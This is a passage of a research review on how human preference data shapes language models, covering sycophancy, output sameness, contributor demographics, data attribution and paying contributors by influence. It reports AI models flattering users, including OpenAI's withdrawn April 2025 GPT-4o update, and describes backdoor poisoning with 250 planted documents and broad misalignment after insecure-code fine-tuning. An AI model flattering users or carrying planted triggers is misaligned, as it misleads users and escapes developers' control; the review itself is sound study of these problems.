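### Length and flattery

Contributors' preferences affect the length of answers more clearly. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people tended to prefer longer answers, and the models wrote longer ones after fine-tuning on people's preferences. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), a model's answers became 60% shorter after researchers fine-tuned it only on comparisons in which people had favoured concise answers. These are separate before-and-after comparisons, but in both, length changed in the direction people preferred.

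Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong, is harder to trace to contributors. In existing preference data, Sharma and colleagues found a correlation between an answer matching the user's views and people preferring it, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training could pass this preference on to the model. Under gentle training, agreement with a false belief increases if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and contributors choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 10, the trained model would agree 65% of the time.

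Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers increased flattery on questions where the reward models scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others. Since only the number of answers changed, this is a controlled test of the amplification, but it doesn't test whether the reward models' bias came from contributors. The reward models also scored correction higher than agreement on most questions, so human preferences don't always push a model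 towards flattery.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person shares the misconception. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do collect ratings from the person who asked. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that had been trained with an added reward based on those ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

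OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before release had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

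This is a case history, not an experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and offered only an "early assessment" of which changes mattered. The ratings also came from unpaid users. Paid contributors who judge other people's conversations may be less swayed by flattery, but they may still choose the answer that seems kinder.

### Sameness

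Chatbots also tend to give the same answer repeatedly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". Every story was about a woman called Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. They attribute much of this sameness to typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like things more after seeing them often, and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to read.

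To measure the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that contributors had rated equally correct. They used the probability that a pretrained model assigned to each answer as a measure of how typical it was. They then modelled the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{before}}(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and zero means none. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each give or take 0.07. Contributors thus rated the more typical answer as more helpful even when both were equally correct. This is still a correlation, because typical answers may also be clearer, and clarity is a good reason to call an answer helpful.

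Putting this reward into the training formula raises each answer's original probability to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha\beta$, so among equally good answers, the common ones become more common. If half of a model's stories are about a lost lover, 30% about a lost friend and 20% about a dying star, the shares become 66%, 24% and 11% with a $\gamma$ of 2, and 92%, 7% and 1% with a $\gamma$ of 5.

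This works against a developer that pays for atypical reasoning. Suppose it recruits people who think unusually and fine-tunes a model on their work until the model takes an unusual but equally sound approach 10% of the time. If it then pays a second group for ordinary preference comparisons and trains the model on those, the figure falls to 1.2% when $\gamma$ is 2. The developer could avoid this by giving the second group a rubric that credits a sound unusual approach, or by leaving such answers out of the comparisons.

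Other stages of training besides preference comparisons also make a model's output less varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of training an open model called Tulu 3. On a scale where 100% is the most varied, the pretrained model scored 45.4%. Fine-tuning cut this to 20.8%, and preference training cut it to 10.8%. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), one version of a model lost most of its variety in fine-tuning and another in preference training. Reinforcement learning on graded mathematics problems also reduced variety, because it concentrated the model's answers on the most common correct method.

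The examples used for fine-tuning can be repetitive. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's stock stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the text they were meant to imitate, and that fine-tuning could correct either too little variety or too much.

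Verbalized sampling restores some of the lost variety without further training. The user asks for, say, five stories and the probability of each, and can ask for only unlikely ones. For the "Without a goodbye" prompt, this produced stories about a friend's email, the last star going out and a disc jockey's collapse. After preference training, Tulu 3 kept about two-thirds of the pretrained model's variety when prompted this way, but less than a quarter when asked for one poem at a time.

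People who compared pairs of jokes rated their variety at 3.01 out of 4 with verbalized sampling and 1.83 with ordinary requests. But asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the gain came from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. Either way, the remedy recovers variety the model already has, so it can't supply a way of reasoning the model never learned.

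### Opinions and backgrounds

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of contributors' backgrounds. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups.

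Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about five points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These differences are modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. A group's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, or its emotional awareness ratings on toxicity.

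The scores don't show which group's judgment was better. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model. Conservative and Black participants had also given the same answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants had, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less.

People within each group also disagreed a great deal, and how the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings cut it by 23, and taking the majority's rating cut it by 16. Using only unanimous ratings cut it by 4 points, though that may be because people disagreed about 85% of the answers, which left little data. Averaging yields no more data than a majority vote but reduced toxicity more, so the minority's ratings seem to have contained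 useful information.

Most preference data sets include little information about who made the choices. PRISM, released in 2024, records the backgrounds of 1,396 people along with their ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 models, so researchers can choose whose ratings to train on. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares training on all of PRISM's ratings with training on ratings from a group that matches the US population and from panels chosen by lottery.

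Even a representative group can't express a preference for an answer they aren't offered. If someone who is grieving would like a religious reply and all four answers are secular, their choice won't show that. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, show how common this problem is. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values, then had 21 models answer the same everyday prompts.

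People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preferences. The 41% figure is approximate because people chose from prepared answers, while the models wrote freely and another model classified the results. When a model gave four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for four answers with "diverse values" raised this to 60%.

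Standard training methods were poor at moving a model towards traditional values or an emphasis on security when they used PRISM's original answers, but did much better with the more varied answers. The team used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public data set of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people made a choice for each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study disagreement directly. People also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

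### What a data set rewards

A developer can look for contributors' tastes before training on them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, represent each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network breaks the differences into recurring features, and a language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant:

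| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a public website) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public preference data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Gives firm opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
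| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 points |

LMArena's voters disfavor refusals, while contributors to Anthropic's data disfavor answers that should have been refusals. A developer that combines the two datasets trains on conflicting preferences and may not know it. These findings are correlations, so people may have chosen an answer for some other reason.

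Movva and colleagues also relabelled LMArena examples in which voters had favoured harmful answers over refusals. Training on the corrected data improved safety by 37% on a standard test, with no loss of overall performance. This improvement is much better evidence that the voters' preference had affected what the model learned.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that summarises preferences as written principles. The researchers used it to explore why people from two regions liked particular models more or less than the average PRISM participant did. They had only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, so the resulting principles are best treated as hypotheses to test on more people.

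### How few examples can change a model

A very small amount of consistent data can change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce nonsense after a particular phrase. At every model size, 250 of these documents were enough, but 100 were not.

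For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. It was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest model, but this didn't weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, not their share of the data. The researchers varied the planted and ordinary text separately, so these are controlled comparisons. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened a similar planted behaviour.

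Narrow training can also have broad effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have picked up the apparent intention behind the examples as well as the code.

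One careless contributor is unlikely to change a chatbot much, because an ordinary contributor's habits are mixed with everyone else's. The planted phrase worked because no other document showed a different response to it, and all 6,000 coding examples showed the same behavior. If 1,000 people make equal numbers of comparisons, and one of them chooses answers with personal anecdotes 70% of the time while the others have no preference, answers with anecdotes are chosen 50.02% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 10, training then raises the odds of an anecdote by less than 1%. If 250 people share the taste, answers with anecdotes are chosen 55% of the time and the odds rise more than sevenfold.

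Hiring more people therefore cancels out individual quirks but not shared ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that contributors' working conditions can bias them all in the same way. If a short time limit leads everyone to favour answers that are easy to skim, checks based on agreement between contributors won't catch the bias.

The averaging also works only where several people's data covers the same subject. If one lawyer writes all of a developer's training problems on New Hampshire wiretapping law, no one else's data offsets that lawyer's personal habits or mistaken reading of a case. Specialists in rare subjects may therefore have more influence than generalists who make thousands of comparisons, at least on questions that only the specialists have covered.

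## Can a model's behaviour be traced to the people who supplied the data?

Suppose a model misreads a New Hampshire precedent, and its developer suspects the training tasks that a lawyer wrote on that subject. The most direct check is to retrain the model without those tasks and see whether the mistake disappears. Researchers call this a leave-one-out test when it removes a single example. They use it as the standard for judging other methods of data attribution, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's output or behaviour.

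### Training again without the data

Such tests are practical on small models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which fit "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The largest model preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. When it was trained without the relevant sentences, that fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

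Facts were harder to remove. The team took out sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that Wikipedia had covered reasonably well, the model's accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could apparently learn or guess many of the answers from other text, so even a retraining test may not trace a correct answer to a single source.

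Retraining a large model without each contributor's data in turn is too expensive to be a routine check. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing power per task, one training run on 1,700 tasks costs about $4.1 million, so testing 20 contributors this way would cost around $80 million. One run per contributor isn't enough, because the same data can produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that this happens because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. Three runs per contributor would cost about $245 million.

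A common compromise is to retrain the model on random subsets of the data and check how well an attribution method predicted the results. The correlation between the predicted and actual results is called the linear datamodelling score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. According to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), this still takes hundreds of training runs.

### The influence function

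An influence function estimates the result of a leave-one-out test without retraining. It calculates what would happen if one example counted very slightly more or less, then extends that result to removing the example completely.

Suppose a model has a single weight, $m$, which training brings as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training minimises the loss, which is the average of $\frac{1}{2}(x_i - m)^2$ over the four numbers $x_i$. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, at the mean of the numbers, so $m = 4$.

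Now give the number 10 a small extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The slope is zero when

$$(m - 4) + \varepsilon(m - 10) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{4 + 10\varepsilon}{1 + \varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, this is nearly $4 + 6\varepsilon$. Each number started with a weight of 1/4 in the average, so removing the 10 means setting $\varepsilon$ to −1/4. The straight-line formula therefore predicts a fall of 6/4, or 1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the average actually falls from 4 to 2, a drop of 2.

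The formula underestimates the change because it treats a curve as a straight line. Removing the 10 ends its influence on $m$ and also gives the three remaining numbers more weight, but the straight line misses the second effect. With 1,000 numbers, the same error would be only 0.1%. The error grows when one person supplied a large share of the data. For example, removing both the 3 and the 10, half the data, lowers $m$ by 2.5, but adding their separate predictions gives a fall of only 1.25.

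A language model has billions of weights, but the steps are the same. Removing example $k$ from $n$ examples leaves the slope of the loss out of balance by $g_k/n$, where $g_k$ is the gradient, a list of how that example's loss changes with each weight. Dividing by the curvature $H$ (how fast the slope changes as the weights move) gives the distance the weights must move to restore the balance. Multiplying by $\nabla\phi$, which is how the behaviour in question changes with each weight, gives the effect on behaviour:

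$$\text{change in behaviour} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} g_k$$

For the four numbers, the behaviour is $m$ itself, so $\nabla\phi$ is 1. The curvature is also 1, and $g_k$ is 4 − 10 = −6, so the result is again −1.5.

This reasoning assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training large models before that point, so in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, and dividing by the curvature no longer works. The usual fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature, which keeps the model's weights close to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that the result then measures how the trained model would respond to extra weight on an example. It doesn't directly predict what a model trained without the example would do.

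### From four numbers to billions of weights

For a model with 8 billion weights, the full table of curvatures would have 64 billion billion entries. Roger Grosse and colleagues made the calculation feasible in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's curvature table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the two tables have about 34 million entries in total, instead of 280 trillion. Researchers had previously applied influence functions to models with up to 300 million weights, and Grosse and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion. But they searched only a small part of the training text, for a small number of outputs.

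Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire 160-billion-token training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each example's gradient to 65,536 numbers and stores it so later searches don't have to recompute it. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar also scales every gradient to the same magnitude, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest.

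The researchers compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 85% of about 5,400 facts, compared with 52% for TrackStar. But when the researchers gave the model one more training step on each passage found, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as BM25's did.

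The passage that states a fact is often not the one that most affects the model's answer. When the model had to name a Dutch writer's native language, for example, TrackStar's top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were plainly noise, such as a podcast listing returned for the question of where Cadillac was founded. The test measures what happens when a model sees a passage once more, so it can't show what the model would have been like without that passage.

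### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the curvature calculation by making many small random changes to a trained model's weights and recording the loss on each training example and on the output of interest. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example probably influenced the output. In the example with four numbers, this method also predicts a fall of 1.5.

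Most methods start from one particular output, so they tend to find training examples with similar wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and calculates which training examples strengthen that pattern. One shortcut skips the gradient calculations and measures how strongly each example activates the pattern.

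*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's output to training examples by testing them in groups, much as labs test pooled blood samples. It divides the training data into many overlapping groups and, for each one, learns a small adjustment to the model that imitates the effect of training on that group. Applying each adjustment shows which groups matter to a given output. The method then looks for a small number of examples that could explain the results across all the groups, which works only if few examples matter much.

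In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from a text the model has generated. They make two copies of the model and train one slightly to make the text more likely and the other slightly to make it less likely. They treat the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies as the most influential.

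| Method | Language models tested | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian influence functions (Kreer and colleagues) | 14 million parameters for accuracy, larger ones for speed | About 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models timed | Matched EK-FAC in retraining tests on images, but did worse on the language model |
| Concept Influence (Kowal and colleagues) | 7 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, or 57 with the shortcut | Removing the examples it ranked highest reduced malicious answers more than a standard influence function did |
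| STRIDE (Dagli and colleagues) | 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, pretrained | 9.9 hours on one graphics processor for the largest | Linear datamodelling score of 0.16–0.18, the best of the methods compared |
| Bidirectional optimisation (Berdoz and colleagues) | Small GPT-2-style models, trained on 2 and 230 million tokens | Two loss measurements on every training passage for each output | Removing its top passages hurt the model more than removing its rivals' choices, in a test on four outputs |

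The best score is still a correlation of only 0.17, which leaves about 97% of the variation unexplained, so STRIDE's ranking of individual examples is only slightly informative. Some of its speed advantage is based on extrapolated running times for rival methods that were too slow to finish. The running time for Concept Influence excludes the curvature calculation, which is slow for a large model.

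Concept Influence provides the most practical evidence, because the researchers removed data and retrained models of a useful size. They also tried several methods on the conversations that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the shortcut ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. Adding the other 95% therefore didn't improve the instruction-following score, although a different 5% might have raised that score just as much.

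### Do these methods find the right examples?

Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences had taught their models each grammatical pattern, so they could check whether influence functions found those sentences. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences were among those they had removed. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", influence functions reached 30% at best, while BM25, a keyword-search method, scored 100% by matching the pronoun. Influence functions did at least as well as BM25 on everything else, but reached only 26–35% on facts.

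Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it might help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts about two things, such as Paris and France, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of them. People who never wrote about a behaviour may therefore deserve part of the credit for it.

*DATE-LM* is a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives on practical tasks. Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best at every task. In one test, they used each method to choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model. The model trained on randomly selected data scored 60.2% on a general-knowledge test. A gradient-based method used 11 times as much computing power as random selection, but its model scored 58.4%. The best score, 62.4%, came from a method that compares the model's internal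 representations of two texts and uses less computing power than the gradient-based one.

The benchmark also tests whether methods can find unsafe examples when there are fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 harmless ones. When the harmless data included polite refusals of dangerous requests, influence methods often flagged the refusals as unsafe. The score for LESS, one of the stronger methods, fell from 0.63 to 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, went from 0.83 to 0.82.

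Attribution did better on facts once the researchers prevented simple word matching, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google in the training evidence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, BM25, a word-matching method, then found 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50. The best gradient-based method found 63%, but so did comparing representations.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) conclude that influence functions mostly don't. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples and tried to trace harmful answers back to the harmful examples. When half of the examples were harmful, three influence methods correctly identified one at least 92% of the time with the Llama 2 model. When 8% were harmful, those methods did so between 0.1% and 7% of the time, while comparing the model's representations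 of the examples still worked about 98% of the time. The harmful examples almost certainly caused the harmful answers, because training on the harmless ones alone left the model about as safe as before.

Li and colleagues attribute the problems with influence functions to errors in approximating the curvature of the loss and to uncertainty about whether training has converged. Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in a model's weights, which may not correspond to changes in its behaviour.

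The studies that found these failures tested cruder approximations than EK-FAC, and Sindlinger and colleagues found that a close relative of EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods they tried. Some failures are also easy to fix. When Chang and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, the share of facts for which a supporting passage ranked in the top ten rose from 1.5% to 39%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend influence functions on theoretical grounds. They derive them by asking how data changes the whole range of models that random training might produce, without assuming that the loss is bowl-shaped.

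Kowal and colleagues reduced malicious behaviour in every setting they tried by removing the training examples that influence methods ranked highest. Their data included bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. Ranking examples by simple similarity worked well when they resembled the behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes, which don't look malicious. A classifier is probably the better choice for removing toxic text, while influence functions are more useful when the training examples don't resemble the behaviour they cause.

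### Finding biased or careless preference labels

Preference comparisons suit influence functions better than most paid data, because the reward model learns directly from each contributor's choices. Each choice pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to that choice. If the model predicts a 95% chance that people prefer answer A, a choice of A has a strength of 0.05 and a choice of B has a strength of 0.95, 19 times as much. Careless mistakes on easy comparisons therefore stand out, but so do honest minority views.

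To tell these apart, the developer can calculate whether each choice makes the reward model better or worse at predicting a small set of trusted judgments. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect complex biases in preference data and help non-expert contributors judge more like experts. The results depend on whose judgments the developer trusts. If the experts all prefer formal prose, a contributor who is good at judging plain language will appear to make the reward model worse.

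A few damaging choices don't show that a contributor is careless, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how the same people judged pairs of similar prompts in widely used data sets. The typical contributor was routinely inconsistent, and the inconsistency didn't come mainly from a few unreliable people. A developer would do better to add up influence over a contributor's whole record than to act on single choices, although removing both 3 and 10 showed that such sums can be too small.

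### Through the reward model and beyond

A choice that affects the reward model reaches the chatbot through further training, which can magnify errors in estimating the choice's effect. Suppose an influence function estimates that one contributor raised the score of flattering answers by 0.01 compared with honest ones, when the true figure was 0.03. With the $\beta$ of 10 used earlier for the strength of training, the developer would expect the odds of flattery to rise by 11%, but they would rise by 35%. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to models trained in several stages, but a reward model adds a step in which the chatbot generates its own training data.

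Reinforcement learning on graded tasks makes tracing even harder, because the model trains on its own attempts. If the developer removed a lawyer's task, the model would make different attempts at every later task, so there is no fixed set of examples to remove one from.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a gap in earlier attribution research. The paper uses attribution to filter out a model's attempts that seem to reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. This could improve training, but it assigns credit or blame to the attempt, not to the person who wrote the task.

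*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in reinforcement learning by planting a behaviour with a known cause in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Nautiyal repeated the training from three random starting points. Ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behaviour, found the right steps more than four times as often as chance. In two of the three runs, this matched or beat the best method aimed at the behaviour. After Nautiyal controlled for how fluent the attempts were, the results for individual attempts changed from run to run, so a bonus based on one such run would depend partly on luck.

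Overlap between contributors would make credit hard to assign even if every calculation were exact. If two lawyers both teach a model that people may record the police, removing either one's tasks changes nothing, because the other's are enough. A leave-one-out test therefore gives neither lawyer any credit. One response is to use Shapley values, which average a contributor's added value over every order in which people could have joined. Paid work can also overlap with the rest of the training data, which may include hundreds of websites discussing the relevant court case.

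Tracing works better for large groups. A developer can fine-tune the same starting model with and without one supplier's data, or on equal amounts of data from different groups, as in the experiment that compared women's and men's ratings. This takes a few training runs and needs no influence function. It can show that a batch of legal tasks gave the model a habit, but not which of the 40 people who wrote them was responsible.

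### What a contributor can find out

Contributors can't run any of these methods on a commercial chatbot, because the methods require the model's weights and usually its training data. Without that access, a contributor can at best look for evidence that a model was trained on a particular text.

A membership test checks whether a model predicts a text unusually well, which can suggest that the model saw the text in training. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried the standard tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they barely beat guessing. For example, a test that flagged 10% of the texts a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't would miss nine in ten of the training texts. If half of all the texts tested were in the training data, a third of the flags would also be wrong.

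Testing many texts together is more reliable than testing one. Among 1,000 texts, the same weak test would flag about 100 if the developer had used them all and about 50 if it had used none, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The contributor would need a fair comparison, though, because a model may predict older or plainer writing better without having seen it. One solution is to write two versions of every answer, submit one at random and keep the other private, but few people would do this for a thousand answers.

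Contributors can test whether a model was trained on their text by marking it in a way that gives a known rate of false alarms. A contributor could choose one of 1,000 invented names at random, use it in a sentence of a submitted answer, and later check which of the names has the highest probability in that sentence under the model. If the model was not trained on the answer, the chosen name would come first one time in 1,000. If 5,000 people ran this test on a model trained on none of their work, about five would wrongly conclude that their work had been used.

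Missed cases are much more common than false alarms, because a model rarely memorises something it has seen once. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted invented passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They couldn't detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times. With longer passages repeated 1,000 times, their test ranked a planted passage above an unseen one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models memorise more, but a contributor who submits one answer still has little chance of detecting it in a model.

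These tests also suit only some kinds of paid work. A mark could survive in a written answer used for fine-tuning, but preference comparisons and rubrics don't give the model any of the contributor's words to reproduce. Many chatbots don't show the probabilities that the tests need, and contributors who plant marks in paid work could break their contracts.

A positive result would show only that the developer had used the text, not that the text had changed the model's behaviour. The developer's records of which batches went into which training run would be much more reliable evidence of use. Contributors rarely have access to those records, and many don't know which company's model to test.

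## Could contributors be paid by their influence on the model?

Under hourly pay, a lawyer who spends four hours on a rule the model already applies correctly earns as much as one who spends four hours on a rule it gets wrong. If developers paid for influence, the second lawyer would earn more, so contributors would have a reason to look for what the model lacks. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's answers would probably earn little, because those answers would teach the model little, and the developer wouldn't have to prove where they came from.

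Estimates of one person's influence on the model are still unreliable. Even with perfect estimates, the developer would have to decide how to divide credit among people whose data overlaps.

### Dividing the credit

The simplest rule pays each contributor their leave-one-out value, which is how much worse the model would be without their data. The Shapley value instead averages what they add over every order in which people could have joined:

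$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $S_i$ is the group that joined before person $i$, and $v$ is the score of a model trained on a group's data.

Suppose A and B hold the same common data and C holds rare data. A model trained on data from A, B or both scores 60. C's data alone gives a score of 10, and C's data with A's, B's or both gives 80. If A leaves, the score stays at 80 because B has the same data, so A's leave-one-out value is 0. So is B's, while C's is 20. The Shapley values come from the six possible orders:

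| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 31.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

The Shapley values add up to the full 80, whereas the leave-one-out values account for only 20. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) also shows that the Shapley value is the only rule, apart from a scaling constant, that meets three conditions: data that never changes the score has zero value, interchangeable contributors have equal value, and a contributor's values on separate tests add up to their value on the tests combined.

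But the Shapley value pays C only about half as much as A, even though nobody else has C's data. This seems to defeat the purpose of paying for what the model lacks. It happens because the example starts with no data. A developer that buys human data usually starts with a model already trained on plenty of common material. If that model scores 60 before anyone joins, A and B add nothing in any order and C always adds 20. Both rules then pay C 20 and the others nothing, so the starting point can matter more than the choice of rule.

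Shapley values also take a lot of computation. With 20 contributors there are more than a million possible groups, and each needs its own training run. Ghorbani and Zou reduce the work by adding contributors' data in randomly sampled orders and stopping once more data barely changes the score.

### Duplicate accounts

Now suppose A registers a second account and uploads the same data again. Each of A's accounts has a Shapley value of 20.8, so A collects 41.7 instead of 31.7, while B's value falls to 20.8. With ten accounts, A would collect 55.3 and B 5.5, but the model is no better in either case.

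Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar describe this weakness in *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), in a proposed market where buyers pay for gains in accuracy. They argue that when goods cost nothing to copy, fairness also requires that sellers not gain by copying them. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the problem in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits. As one party added up to four copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. The gain disappeared when the researchers replaced accuracy with a different measure of the data's value.

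Another defence is to average differently, as the Banzhaf value does by giving equal weight to every group that a contributor could join. A's Banzhaf value is 32.5 with one account, and two accounts earn 16.25 each, so A gains nothing from the second account. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that payment rules resist copying better when they put more weight on medium-sized and large groups. A large group probably contains the original already, so a copy adds little.

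But Banzhaf values don't add up to the model's score. In the example, they total 82.5 before A makes the copy and 67.5 afterwards. If the developer rescales them to share out a fixed 80, copying becomes profitable again, raising A's payment from 31.5 to 38.5. Even without rescaling, A's copy halves B's value, so a contributor could use copies to reduce a rival's payment.

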